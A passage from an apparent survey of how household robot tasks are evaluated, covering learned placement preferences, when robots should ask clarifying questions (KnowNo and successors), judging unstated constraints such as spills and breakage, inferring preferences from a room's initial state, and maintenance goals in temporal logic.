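A robot could try to learn why people choose certain placements instead of collecting more examples of them. Fashae and colleagues propose four considerations: whether an object fits the layout of the room, whether the things someone uses often are easy to reach, whether related objects are together, and whether other people would expect to find the object there. After each task, participants rated statements about these considerations and their satisfaction with the result.

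Participants who agreed more strongly with the statements about layout or related objects were also more satisfied. An increase of one standard deviation in either rating roughly tripled the odds of a higher satisfaction category. The same increase multiplied the odds by 1.9 for ease of reach and by 1.6 for other people's expectations, though the latter result could have been chance. The results suggest that conformity to custom explains less of a person's satisfaction than the layout of the room or the grouping of objects. They don't show that following these principles makes people satisfied, because participants rated both their reasons and their satisfaction after the fact.

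The researchers then gave four participants' priorities to a planning program and compared its arrangements with ones the participants had made. The program put between 40 and 90 per cent of objects where the participant had put them. In one living room, the participant had put a throw pillow on the sofa and a magazine on the coffee table. The program put the pillow in a decorative bowl and the magazine on a side table. Each counts as one error, although almost anyone would object to the pillow and many people wouldn't mind about the magazine. Nobody asked the participants whether they would accept the program's arrangements, so the figures measure agreement with a past choice.

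### New habits and shared homes

Past placements become less reliable when habits change. Someone who has moved the cleaning spray to a high shelf because a child has learned to walk will no longer accept it in the low cupboard, even if it was there in four of the five arrangements the robot has seen. PARSEC can't test how quickly a robot adapts, because it uses each of a person's arrangements in turn as the target and the other five as history, regardless of the order the person made them in.

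Ramachandruni and Chernova want ContextSortLM to ignore odd placements, such as a coffee mug that someone left in the fridge. But the first sign of a new habit is also a single object in an unusual place, so a robot that ignores outliers will take longer to notice the change. If the robot instead follows every new observation, it will copy accidental placements like the mug in the fridge.

In a shared home, a robot can mistake two people's placements for one person's habits. If one resident always keeps the cups in the cupboard and the other always keeps them on the worktop, a robot that doesn't know who put them there sees cups in both places and could conclude that either is acceptable. But each resident accepts only one, so any placement would be wrong for one of them. PARSEC and APOR assign each arrangement to a single user, and Collin and Ayub leave homes with several users to future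 work.

If the places two residents accept for the cups overlap, the robot can use one that suits both. For example, if one accepts the cupboard or the hook and the other accepts the hook or the worktop, the cups can go on the hook. If one insists on the cupboard and the other on the worktop, no place suits both, and observing either person further won't change that. In that case, the residents have to agree on a rule before anyone can judge whether the robot has put the cups away correctly.

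## KnowNo: asking when several end states fit

When past placements don't show where a user wants the cup, the robot can ask. It shouldn't ask about everything, so it needs a rule for deciding when an instruction is too unclear to act on. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) proposes such a rule, KnowNo, for robots that use a large language model to choose their next action. The user sets a target success rate, such as 85 per cent, and the robot asks as often as necessary to reach it.

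### From scores to a question

The language model receives the instruction and a written description of the scene, then proposes four different next actions. Software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and turns the five into a multiple-choice question. The model outputs a letter, and the probability it assigns to each letter is the confidence score for that option.

A model can be very confident and wrong, so KnowNo adjusts for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses earlier cases with known answers. Suppose there are N of these calibration cases. In case i, the user intended option yᵢ, and the model's confidence in it was f(xᵢ, yᵢ). The case gets the score

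κᵢ = 1 − f(xᵢ, yᵢ),

which is high if the model gave the intended option little confidence. For a permitted failure rate ε, the cut-off is

q = the k-th lowest score, where k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

In a new case, the prediction set contains every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q. If the set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot asks the user to choose.

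Suppose in ten calibration cases, the model's confidence in the intended option was 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79, 0.72, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.12. The scores are 0.05, 0.09, 0.12, 0.16, 0.21, 0.28, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.88. For a target of 80 per cent, k is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, rounded up to 9. The ninth-lowest score is 0.70, so an option needs a confidence of at least 0.30. For a target of 90 per cent, k is 10 and an option needs only 0.12. The table applies both cut-offs to "put the cup away".

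| Option | Confidence | In the set at 80 per cent? | In the set at 90 per cent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cupboard | 0.48 | Yes | Yes |
| Hook | 0.34 | Yes | Yes |
| Dishwasher | 0.13 | No | Yes |
| Back of the counter | 0.03 | No | No |
| Not listed | 0.02 | No | No |

The robot asks in both cases, but the higher target gives the user three options instead of two. For a target of 95 per cent, k would be 11. With only ten cases, there is no eleventh score, so the set would have to include every option and the robot would always ask.

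The method works because a new case from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 11 scores, so it has a 9/11 chance, or about 82 per cent, of scoring no higher than the ninth-lowest calibration score. This is an average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set of ten could give a much lower chance. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter cut-off, chosen so that 99 per cent of calibration sets of that size would meet the target.

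The calculation doesn't require the model's confidence to be accurate, but a poor model leads to larger sets and more questions. For example, KnowNo still met the target with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E. It would have asked for help in 86 per cent of kitchen tasks, compared with 67 per cent with Google's PaLM 2.

### The tests in 2023

Ren and colleagues tested three types of unclear instruction about blocks and bowls in simulation, with a target success rate of 85 per cent. The robot needed help in 18 per cent of cases when the instruction used an unusual name, such as "receptacle" for a bowl. It needed help in 79 per cent when the number was unclear, as in "a few blocks", and in 69 per cent when the position was unclear, as in "next to the green bowl".

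KnowNo was also tested on real robots. One sorted toy food for an imaginary person whose tastes were only partly specified, and another did kitchen tasks such as putting a drink in one of two drawers.

| Test | Target (%) | Correct plan (%) | Task completed (%) | Attempts with a question (%) | Correct plan without asking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | 75 | 76 | 74 | 92 | 41 |
| Kitchen tasks | 85 | 87 | 76 | 67 | 62 |

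The share of correct plans met the targets, but the kitchen robot completed fewer tasks because its movements succeeded only about 86 per cent of the time. Asking for help clearly improved the results, though the robot had to ask often. A simpler method, which adds options until their total confidence passes a cut-off, needed help in 81 per cent of kitchen tasks to get the same share of plans right.

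These results are mainly of historical interest, since the language models are several generations old. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to produce smaller prediction sets, so it asks fewer questions. Ivanova and colleagues tested KnowNo and two related methods on their kitchen instructions, using models from GPT-3.5 to Llama 3. All three struggled, and the researchers concluded that token probabilities are probably a poor measure of a model's uncertainty.

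### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee holds if new tasks resemble the calibration tasks, the user answers correctly, the written scene description is complete, and the robot can carry out the chosen action. It limits the failure rate over all tasks together, so the robot can fail more often than that on a particular instruction. In one published example, the instruction was "Put the soda in the drawer", with a Coke and a Sprite on the counter and two drawers below. All four combinations of soda and drawer fit the instruction. The user meant the Coke and the top drawer, and KnowNo's set contained only that option, so the robot would have acted correctly without asking, although a user who meant the Sprite could have given the same instruction.

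If someone asks for a fruit, either the apple or the orange may be acceptable. Ren and colleagues handle such cases by calibrating on whichever acceptable option the model is most confident in. The prediction set then contains at least one acceptable option at the target rate. If it contains both, the robot asks the user to choose, even though either would do.

The guarantee weakens when people disagree about the intended answer and researchers label the calibration cases by majority vote. If six in ten households want their cups in the cupboard, a prediction set that contains only the cupboard always includes the voted answer, but includes the household's own answer only 60 per cent of the time. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) shows this on artificial data with three overlapping categories, where sets calibrated on voted labels included the true label much less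 often than intended.

One remedy is to keep several people's answers for each calibration case. According to *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025), the original version of this method guarantees a rate of only 1 − 2α for a permitted error α (80 per cent when α is 10 per cent), while a newer version restores 1 − α (90 per cent). Both versions still assume that each person has an answer. If a user has never thought about where the cup should go, there is no intended option for the set to contain. Asking may lead the user to choose one, but they might choose differently another day.

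### Asking on physical robots

KnowNo's language model works from a written list of objects. *Robotic Task Ambiguity Resolution via Natural Language Interaction* (Chisari, von Hartz and colleagues, 2025) trained a vision-language model, AmbResVLM, to work from a camera image instead. The model lists the objects the task involves, checks whether several things in the image fit the description, and if so asks which one the user means. It then uses the answer to locate the right object. *CLUE* (2026) detects ambiguity from its model's attention, which spreads over several parts of the image when more than one object fits.

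AmbResVLM asks far too often. On photographs of real rooms, it flagged 78 per cent of the ambiguous instructions, but only 48 per cent of the instructions it flagged were ambiguous. If half of the test instructions were ambiguous, as in the whole dataset, it also flagged about 85 per cent of the clear ones, and a model that always asked would have had a better combined score.

With a real robot arm, AmbResVLM raised the average success rate across three tasks, including placing a cup on a tray, from 69.6 to 97.1 per cent. Nearly four fifths of this gain came from tests in which the user wanted a different object from the one in the demonstrations, such as the yellow cup instead of the blue one. The baseline usually picked the demonstrated object, and the user had no way to request another. The gain therefore shows the value of letting the user specify an object, and a robot that followed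 a more precise instruction without asking might have done as well.

*Ask-to-Clarify* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combined dialogue and control of the robot's arm in one system. The system learned to ask questions from 1,150 generated conversations, each with one to three rounds of questions. Given instructions like "put the fruit on the plate", with several fruits available, it completed 82.7 per cent of 220 attempts on a real robot. An attempt counted as complete only if the robot used the object the user meant. The success rate was nearly the same when the researchers gave the system the precise instruction from the start, so misunderstandings in the dialogue lowered it very little.

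The experiments didn't test the same robot on ambiguous instructions without the dialogue. Nine of the 11 tasks had three possible targets and two had two, so a robot that guessed at random would have chosen correctly about 36 per cent of the time. With the same motor skills, it would have completed roughly 30 per cent of the attempts.

Sometimes the robot should look again before it asks. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) describes experiments in which a real robot moves its camera to find hidden objects or to see details that distinguish similar ones. If the user asks for "the cup with the handle", a new view may show that only one cup has a handle, so the robot doesn't need to ask. If two do, the robot still has to ask which one the user means, but the view can help it word the question.

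### How an answer changes the verdict

A user's answer narrows the set of acceptable end states before the robot acts. If the instruction is "Put the fruit on the plate", an apple, a peach or an orange would be correct, but once the user has said "the peach", only the peach is. A judge that sees only the original instruction will still accept any of the three.

Suppose two robots each make 100 attempts and each get a fruit onto the plate 90 times. The first asks and always uses the peach. The second never asks and picks one of the three fruits at random. The user is satisfied with 90 of the first robot's attempts and about 30 of the second's. A judge with only the original instruction scores both at 90 per cent, so asking appears to have no benefit.

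The judge therefore needs the answer as well as the instruction. Lin and colleagues' system would make this easy, because the model writes out the precise instruction before it moves the arm, and a judge could use it. The same applies to a judge like PROVE's, which writes its criterion before looking at the outcome. An answer can also widen a judge's standard. If the user says any fruit will do, a judge that expects the peach from the demonstration should accept the apple too.

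One answer from the user is rarely enough to settle a request like "tidy the desk up". *CLARA* (Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues, 2026) used a model to ask the user where things should go and then describe the finished scene, for example with the books on the left shelf and the pens in the top drawer. It also generated a picture for the user to confirm. Six participants rated how well the picture matched what they intended, from 1 to 5. The average was 2.90, compared with 1.40 for Google's Gemini 2.0, which produced a picture without asking questions. Asking helped, but 2.90 is slightly below the middle of the scale. The work dates from early 2025 and involved no robot.

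The written description would be more useful to a judge than the picture, because the picture also specifies details that nobody discussed. Bekris and colleagues suggest rewarding a robot for visual similarity to the picture, which would have the same problem as goal photographs.

### When a question is worth the interruption

A user who gave KnowNo's kitchen robot 20 tasks a day like those in the test would have to answer about 13 questions a day. Real instructions are probably clearer than test instructions, but even a few questions a day could become annoying. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) studied the trade-off between asking fewer questions and succeeding more often. In simulation, a robot had to fetch one particular object, such as a green cup, and asked a simulated user yes-or-no questions to identify it. The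 robot succeeded more often when it was allowed more questions. The standard version succeeded in 89.8 per cent of attempts in unfamiliar rooms, but asked 2.6 times as many questions as necessary.

They also scored efficiency. If K is the smallest number of questions that would identify the object, a successful attempt scores

1 ÷ (1 + |relevant questions − K| + irrelevant questions),

and a failed one scores 0. One unnecessary question halves the score, which is a severe penalty. One question too few also halves it, even if the robot guesses correctly.

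The difficulty of the questions matters as well as their number. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, point out that users give wrong or uncertain answers to questions they find hard, which leads to further questions. Their method therefore accounts for both how easily a person can answer a question and how many objects the answer would rule out.

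The alternative is to act on a default. Asking is worthwhile if

p × L > c,

where p is the probability that the default is wrong, L is the cost of a wrong choice, and c is the cost of the question. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the cup belongs on the hook, and moving it there later takes 30 seconds. The expected loss is 6 seconds, so a question that takes 10 seconds isn't worth asking. Throwing away a document that takes an hour to replace is different. Even a 2 per cent chance of error gives an expected loss of 72 seconds.

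KnowNo's cut-off depends only on confidence, so it treats two options with the same confidence alike, whether the mistake would be a cup on the wrong shelf or a metal bowl in the microwave. Many household mistakes are also permanent. *DialFRED* (2022), a benchmark for robots that ask questions, lists irreversible changes to objects among the reasons household tasks are harder than navigation.

Ivanova and colleagues divide ambiguous instructions by type. In their dataset, 42 per cent depend on the user's preferences, 42.5 per cent on common sense and 15.5 per cent on safety. They want the robot to always ask about preferences, to rely mostly on common sense where it applies, and to be more willing to ask an obvious question when safety is involved. The rule for safety is sensible, but asking about every preference seems excessive when the user can easily correct a wrong choice.

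Memory can reduce how often a robot has to ask, because one answer about the cup can settle many later requests. *PARAssist* (2026) describes earlier systems that fill in a user's preferences from past conversations. A robot can also leave the cup where it is, as APOLLO can with objects that don't seem to belong anywhere. That is easy to reverse, but the cup still isn't put away.

Defaults make the later verdict harder because they leave the criterion unsettled. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) observes that a request can have several reasonable interpretations even when its meaning seems obvious to the user. A user who thinks the cup obviously belongs on the hook won't have said so, and may not complain about finding it in the cupboard. A judge can't tell this silence from approval. If the user moves the cup to the hook, the judge learns as much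 as it would have from an answer, but only after the robot has put the cup in the wrong place.

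## Unstated constraints on how a task may be finished

A robot puts a cup in the right cupboard but knocks over a glass on the way. A checker that tests only the cup's position reports success. Many users would not consider the task successful, even though the instruction never mentioned the glass.

The objection depends on how the attempt ended. If the glass is still lying on its side, the robot has violated a constraint on the end state. Other such constraints require the cup to stand upright and not roll out when someone opens the door. A judge can check these in the last frame, but needs a frame from the start to see that the glass has moved. If the robot stood the glass up again, the final state is fine and the objection is to the process, as it is with rough handling or a spill that the robot wiped up. An objection can also be social, as when the robot takes a cup that a guest is still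 drinking from, even if it breaks and spills nothing and the cup ends up in the cupboard.

*Task Success is not Enough* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines undesirable goal states as those that satisfy the instruction but not common human preferences. Faults in how a task is carried out fit this definition if the state includes the history of the attempt, as in BEHAVIOR, which stores the highest temperature a piece of chicken has reached.

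### A behaviour critic from 2024

Nobody can list every preference of this kind in advance, so Guan and colleagues tested whether a vision-language model could find faults without a list. They collected 175 videos of 51 household tasks and arranged them into 114 test cases, each with an instruction, two videos with the same fault and one video of the task done well. In most videos, a person in a real home played the robot, using a grabber tool that looks like a gripper.

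Even the faulty attempts reached the goal. In one, the gripper moves a spatula to the correct side of the table but pushes a pot of eggs towards the edge. In another, it accidentally presses the pump on a bottle of facial cleanser before putting the bottle on the right tray. Other faults include spilling orange juice and dropping a bowl into its box, where it bounces before landing upright.

The main critic was GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model in January 2024. It received the instruction and up to 30 frames, and had to identify any undesirable, harmful or risky behaviour. The prompt included a note that there might be none. In the table, recall is the share of the annotated faults the model identified, and precision is the share of its criticisms that were correct. Both come from the faulty videos only. The balanced accuracies can be calculated from the first two columns.

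| Critic | Faulty videos flagged (%) | Good videos passed (%) | Balanced accuracy | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 93.0 | 6.1 | 0.50 | 69.4 | 62.2 |
| GPT-4V, corrected by people | 78.1 | 98.2 | 0.88 | 62.8 | 98.0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 43.0 | 71.9 | 0.57 | 18.2 | 44.9 |

GPT-4V identified about seven in ten of the faults, which would save a human reviewer some work. But it also flagged faults in 94 per cent of the good videos, so it was no better than guessing at judging whether an attempt was acceptable.

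Nearly all of this was a problem with the evidence, not the criterion. The 262 criticisms of faulty videos referred 116 times to events that had not happened. Only two objected to a real event that did no harm. One of them faulted the robot for releasing scissors above a table, where they might have fallen, although the person receiving them already had a firm hold. In the "corrected by people" test, the researchers told GPT-4V which events in its criticisms had not occurred, and it withdrew almost all of its false complaints. In another test, GPT-4 received a written account of each attempt instead of the video and found the fault in 110 of 114 cases.

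Language models in 2024 therefore seem to have been fairly good at recognizing what people dislike. But the test was easy. The written accounts were only a few sentences long and included the fault, and the researchers chose the faults and decided which criticisms were valid. The videos contained few events that reasonable people would disagree about, so the model had few chances to invent a requirement.

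A critic that nearly always finds fault is also hard to use in training. Guan and colleagues had a language model write a control program for a robot arm and revise it until the critic found no fault. If a good attempt has a 6.1 per cent chance of passing each review, it will need about 16 reviews on average. The criticisms helped on some of the five tasks. A single criticism was enough to make the robot turn the scissors around before handing them over, and after about five rounds it stopped squashing the bread. When the robot took a spoon out of a jar of pasta sauce, the critic flagged drips on the counter but not the need to wait for the sauce to run off. The revised program moved the spoon along a different path, and the spoon kept dripping.

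### Counting collisions and damage

Several recent benchmarks use simulator data to check how safely a robot carried out a task. *IS-Bench* (2025) tests household agents that use vision-language models and checks, before or after particular risky steps, whether the agent dealt with the risk. The agents completed fewer than 40 per cent of the tasks safely. In most of the 32 task instances in *OopsieVerse* (2026), an easy strategy reaches the goal but risks damage, while a safer one takes more care.

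*RoboPRO* (2026) compared three robot policies in clean and cluttered scenes. Clutter lowered their success rates by 9 to 13 percentage points and raised the rate of collisions with objects much more, from 0.03 to between 0.27 and 0.37. Measuring only completion would therefore miss most of the effect of clutter.

But a collision isn't necessarily a fault. A person who puts a cup into a full cupboard also touches the other cups. *PACT* (2026), a method for training safer policies, treats an unexpected fingertip touch as a violation, along with dropping an object or tipping it over by more than 60 degrees. A strict definition may be useful in training, because a robot that touches things by accident will eventually break one. But using it to judge a single attempt would mean failing many results that users would accept.

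*MANIGUARD* (2026) evaluates completion and safety separately, so an attempt can be a safe success, an unsafe success, a safe failure or an unsafe failure. Because a robot that never moves commits no violations, the benchmark also reports how often violations occur among attempts in which the robot touched a relevant object.

### A crushed jelly and spilled marbles

In *LLM4Robot-Bench*, Yu, Meng and colleagues (2026) instead give each attempt a single verdict, counting it as a success only if it reaches the goal and satisfies every process constraint. They tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on 16 household tasks with two robot arms. With three attempts per task in each setting, it succeeded in 45.8 per cent of attempts on real robots and 41.7 per cent in a matching simulation.

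In two nearly identical tasks, the robot has to lift a peeled orange segment or a piece of jelly, put it back on its box and let go. Only the instruction for the orange prohibits damage, but crushing the jelly still counts as a failure. Astra succeeded with the orange in five of six attempts and with the jelly in none. In the failures that Yu and colleagues describe, the jelly never left the box, so the unstated condition probably didn't determine the verdict.

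They also say that their criteria add no "unrequested completion steps". For example, a robot that pulls the cap off a pen can finish with both parts still in its grippers. The distinction is sensible because a user who asks for a lift and return obviously wants the jelly whole, while someone who wants a pen opened may be about to take it.

The benchmark is less strict about spills. In another task, the robot must pour 12 marbles from one cup into another until the first is empty. It passes if at least six marbles stay in the second cup, even if the other six are on the floor. All six of Astra's attempts passed. Most people who asked for this would expect the marbles to end up in the cup, so here the criterion omits a condition that users have in mind.

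### Inferring constraints from an intact vase

Benchmark designers can write constraints for 16 tasks, but not for every home. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) propose inferring some constraints from the state in which the robot finds the room. In their example, Alice asks a robot to go to a door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. The vase is intact even though Alice has been walking around the room for some time. She would probably have broken it by now if she didn't care about it, so the robot can infer that it should avoid the vase.

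Their algorithm considers different rewards that Alice might have been pursuing, each described by a list of weights θ. For each one, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories τ that could have led to the state s₀ in which the robot starts:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), over all histories τ that end in s₀

It then looks for the weights that make s₀ most likely, taking into account how plausible the weights were to begin with. The model assumes that Alice usually chooses actions that serve her goals, and chooses at random between those that serve them equally well.

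A room with only two states, "vase intact" and "vase broken", shows how this works. A broken vase stays broken. Alice crosses the room once a day and can walk through the vase or around it, and both routes are equally convenient. If she is indifferent to the vase, she breaks it with probability 0.5 on each crossing. If she cares, suppose the probability is 0.1. After T crossings,

p(intact | indifferent) = 0.5ᵀ and p(intact | cares) = 0.9ᵀ.

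If the robot initially considers both possibilities equally likely, an intact vase changes the probability that Alice cares to

0.9ᵀ ÷ (0.9ᵀ + 0.5ᵀ).

This is 64 per cent after one crossing, 95 per cent after five and 99.7 per cent after ten. The robot learns this without seeing Alice do anything.

The inference fails if Alice never had a chance to break the vase. If it stands in a corner that she never walks through, it stays intact whether or not she cares. The probability of finding it intact is then 1 in both cases, so the robot's estimate remains at 50 per cent. Shah and colleagues tested this case in a simple simulated grid, and their robot walked through the vase. They compared their method with two others that avoid side effects by penalizing change.

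| Method | Vase in the way | Fragile toy train | Harvest apples without being asked | Replace the train's battery without being asked | Vase far from Alice's route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the instruction only | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Penalize every change | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Penalize making states unreachable | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
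| Infer preferences from the initial state | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The toy train moves around a track by itself. The robot that penalized every change broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. The robot that inferred Alice's preferences had no reason to keep the train in place, only to keep it working.

This robot did better with the distant vase when Alice's starting position was unknown. It then had to consider histories in which she walked past the vase, so the intact vase became informative again.

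The owner of a room may also dislike the state it is in. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), which extends the method to more complex simulations, gives the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A robot can't tell from the mess how clean he wants the room. The original method also requires a complete model of how the world works and a hand-written list of relevant features, such as the number of broken vases.

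Most tasks require the robot to change something. If a table is covered in dishes, the initial state suggests that Alice wants them there, even though she has asked the robot to clear it. Shah and colleagues add the reward inferred from the initial state to the reward from the instruction and adjust their relative weights. For judging an attempt, the initial state is probably most useful for objects unrelated to the task.

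### Expectations that conflict

Social expectations are harder to infer from a room, and they can conflict. In *ROBOT VALUES*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) built 8,707 household scenarios in which a robot has to choose between actions that serve different values. In one, a hallway floor is wet and a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. The robot could mop the floor so that nobody slips, or try to comfort her. Neither choice is simply correct, and someone could criticize the robot for either.

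Language models generated the scenarios, the possible actions and the reactions of the people affected, and an image model drew the scenes, so the dataset doesn't show what real residents would want. Han and colleagues tested how ten vision-language models used in robotics chose among the actions. Without further instructions, the models tended to choose actions that favoured safety or accommodated people's routines, and less often chose actions that protected privacy.

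The researchers then told the models which value to prioritize. The models chose a suitable action in 65 to 80 per cent of cases when this was the value they had already favoured, but in only 13.4 to 24.6 per cent when it was a different one. Random choice would have been right about 20 per cent of the time. The models did little better when they had correctly identified which value each action served.

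Most of these models were small, and when Han and colleagues trained one on part of the dataset, its accuracy in the conflicting cases rose from 18.0 to 77.8 per cent. They tested models that choose actions, not models that judge attempts. But if models that judge attempts have the same weakness, telling one that a household values privacy above tidiness may not change its verdict.

### Telling an expectation from an invention

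A judge that looks for unstated requirements may infer some that nobody has. For *HomeGuard*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognize when something in the scene makes an ordinary command dangerous. They also treat excessive caution as an error, and report that their model reduces it while identifying more of the real risks.

SimAudit counted a checker's unstated requirements as defects, yet LLM4Robot-Bench is right to reject a crushed jelly, even though the user never said to keep it intact. Deciding which unstated requirements a checker should enforce therefore has to depend on something other than what the user said.

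One possible rule is to count a condition if most users would object when the robot violates it. Raters should say whether they would reject the result, not whether they would prefer a different one, because many people might like all the cup handles to point the same way, but few would say that a robot had failed to put a cup away because of its handle. Under this rule, the jelly must stay whole, but a stapler turned by 5 degrees does not count as a failure. The rule can overrule an individual user, however, as majority standards for tidying do. Researchers also rarely collect the data it requires. Guan and colleagues, for example, judged for themselves which criticisms were valid.

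Under another rule, the judge compares the result with the state before the task and holds the robot responsible only for what it changed. The judge then rightly doesn't require the robot to close a door that was open from the start, but does require it to close a door it opened itself. The rule fails when the task includes fixing something. If the robot puts a dirty cup among the clean ones, the user who finds it will still complain, even though the cup was dirty before the robot touched it. Some changes are also welcome, such as pouring away cold coffee before putting the cup in the dishwasher.

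A judge could also count only harm that nobody can undo, which would separate a broken glass from one lying on its side. But a puddle on the floor is a nuisance even though someone can wipe it up, and some permanent changes are what the user asked for, such as slicing a loaf of bread. Shah and colleagues make this objection to methods that penalize all irreversible effects.

The table applies the three rules to a robot that puts a cup away. Some readers may disagree with the judgements in the last column.

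| What the robot did | Would most users reject the result? | Did the robot cause the problem or change? | Is it permanent? | Should it count as a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a glass | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Left a glass lying on its side | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Put a dirty cup with the clean ones | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Left a door open that was already open | No | No | No | No |
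| Poured away cold coffee first | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Used a shelf that this user keeps for allergy-safe dishes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The question about most users gives the right answer in five of the six cases, the comparison with the initial state in four, and permanence in two. These cases are meant to show how the rules fail, so the counts don't indicate how often each rule would be right in real homes.

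Under the best test, an unstated condition is legitimate if this user holds it or, when nobody knows what the user wants, if most people who saw the scene and the attempt would reject the result because of it. A condition that comes only from the demonstration or the checker's code fails this test. The initial state helps a judge work out what the robot caused, but isn't enough by itself to establish whether that was a fault. Permanence affects how serious a fault is.

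The allergy shelf is still a difficult case. If the user never mentioned it and nothing in the kitchen indicated what it was for, the robot couldn't have known, but the cup is still in the wrong place. This should count as a failure when scoring the result, but not when scoring the robot's decision. If a judge can give only one verdict, the people who use it need to know whether it measures the result or the decision.

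## Reaching a state and keeping it

A robot told to "tidy the kitchen" has finished once the kitchen is tidy, but one told to "keep the kitchen tidy" still has to act when someone later leaves a dirty pan on the hob. The acceptable arrangements of the kitchen may be the same for both instructions, so the final state alone doesn't show whether the robot kept the kitchen tidy all day or tidied it once, just before the recording ended.

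### When an agent may drop a goal

In agent programming, where software chooses its actions by its goals, "tidy the kitchen" is called an achievement goal and "keep the kitchen tidy" a maintenance goal. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), set out when an agent can drop a goal it is committed to. An agent with what they call a persistent goal believes that a condition is false now and wants it to be true later. It keeps the goal until it believes either that the condition has come true or that it never will. A robot committed to tidying the kitchen can therefore stop once it believes that the kitchen is tidy or that it can never get into the room.

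*Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* (de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, 2002) introduced GOAL, a programming language that makes dropping a goal automatic. Its goals are declarative, so each describes a state to reach rather than a sequence of actions. The program stores the agent's beliefs and goals separately, and no goal may follow from the beliefs, so the goal of a tidy kitchen disappears as soon as the agent believes that the kitchen is tidy. This happens even if the belief is false, so an agent that overlooks the pan has no reason to look again. "Keep the kitchen tidy" doesn't fit this scheme, because the goal would disappear whenever the kitchen was tidy.

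GOAL also permits goals that can't be true at the same time, such as being at home and at the movies, because the agent can reach them one after the other. Maintenance goals are more restrictive. A robot can open a window and close it later, but it can't keep the window both open and closed over the same period.

Harland, Morley and colleagues (2013), in *An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents*, give definitions for both types:

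achieve(κ, S, F)

maintain(κ, C, R, P, S, F)

Here κ is the condition under which the goal applies, S is the success condition and F is the failure condition. If the agent completes a plan for an achievement goal and S is still false, it has to choose another plan, unless F is true. For a maintenance goal, C is the condition to keep, R is the recovery goal and P is the preventive goal. The use of R and P comes from *Maintenance Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Duff, Thangarajah and Harland, 2014). In reactive maintenance the agent adopts R once C is false, while in proactive maintenance it adopts P when it predicts that C will become false. A reactive robot washes the pan after someone leaves it on the hob, while a proactive one also empties the dishwasher before dinner so that the plates won't pile up.

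Harland and colleagues describe a Mars rover that must keep its battery at 10 per cent or more. If the charge drops below that, the rover recharges to at least 30 per cent. If it predicts such a drop, it recharges to at least 60 per cent beforehand. The goal's success condition is "false", which never holds, so the rover can fail at the task but never complete it.

### Four formulas for a kitchen

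Temporal logic expresses the difference more exactly. It adds symbols for time to ordinary logic, including ◇ for "eventually" and □ for "always". *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (Yadav and Sardina, 2012) uses a version in which a formula describes an infinite sequence of states, whereas a recording covers only a finite part of such a sequence. Let p mean that the kitchen is tidy, and suppose everyone agrees on what "tidy" means and the camera sees everything.

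| Formula | In words | What it requires of the kitchen | Can a finite recording prove it? | Can a finite recording disprove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ◇p | Eventually p | It is tidy at least once | Yes, with one tidy moment | No, it may become tidy later |
| □p | Always p | It is never untidy | No, it may become untidy later | Yes, with one untidy moment |
| ◇□p | Eventually always p | At some point it becomes tidy for good | No | No |
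| □◇p | Always eventually p | After every mess, it becomes tidy again | No | No |

A user who says "Tidy the kitchen" probably wants the kitchen to become tidy and stay tidy, at least until somebody cooks, which is closer to ◇□p. The instruction itself is closest to ◇p, which is satisfied even if the kitchen is tidy for only half a second.

For "keep the kitchen tidy", □p ("always p") is too strict, because one pan on the hob violates it, whatever the robot does afterwards. *Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2021) makes this objection to earlier research that translated such tasks as □p. Its example is keeping a lawn green. A gardener who revives a brown patch is doing the job, although the lawn wasn't always green.

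□◇p allows lapses but puts no limit on their length. Suppose a household cooks three times a day, starting at 8 in the morning. One robot clears up within half an hour of each mess, so the kitchen is untidy for at most 1.5 hours a day. Another waits until just before midnight, leaving the kitchen untidy for nearly 16 hours. If they continue like this forever, both robots satisfy □◇p and violate □p, and photographs taken at midnight would look the same. Only the first robot satisfies a rule that the kitchen may never be untidy for more than an hour at a time. A recording can also show that a robot has broken this rule, by capturing one mess that lasts longer.

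A judge can prove success only if the task has an end. If the user wants the kitchen kept tidy until the guests leave, with no mess lasting over an hour, a recording of the whole period can prove that the robot succeeded. Without an end, the judge can report only that the robot has kept the kitchen tidy so far.

### Between reaching and keeping

Many everyday instructions require a state that lasts, but don't require the robot to maintain it indefinitely. Someone who wants a cup on the shelf expects it to stay there after the robot lets go. The cup will normally stay put without further work until something disturbs it, so a judge only needs to check the shelf shortly after the release.

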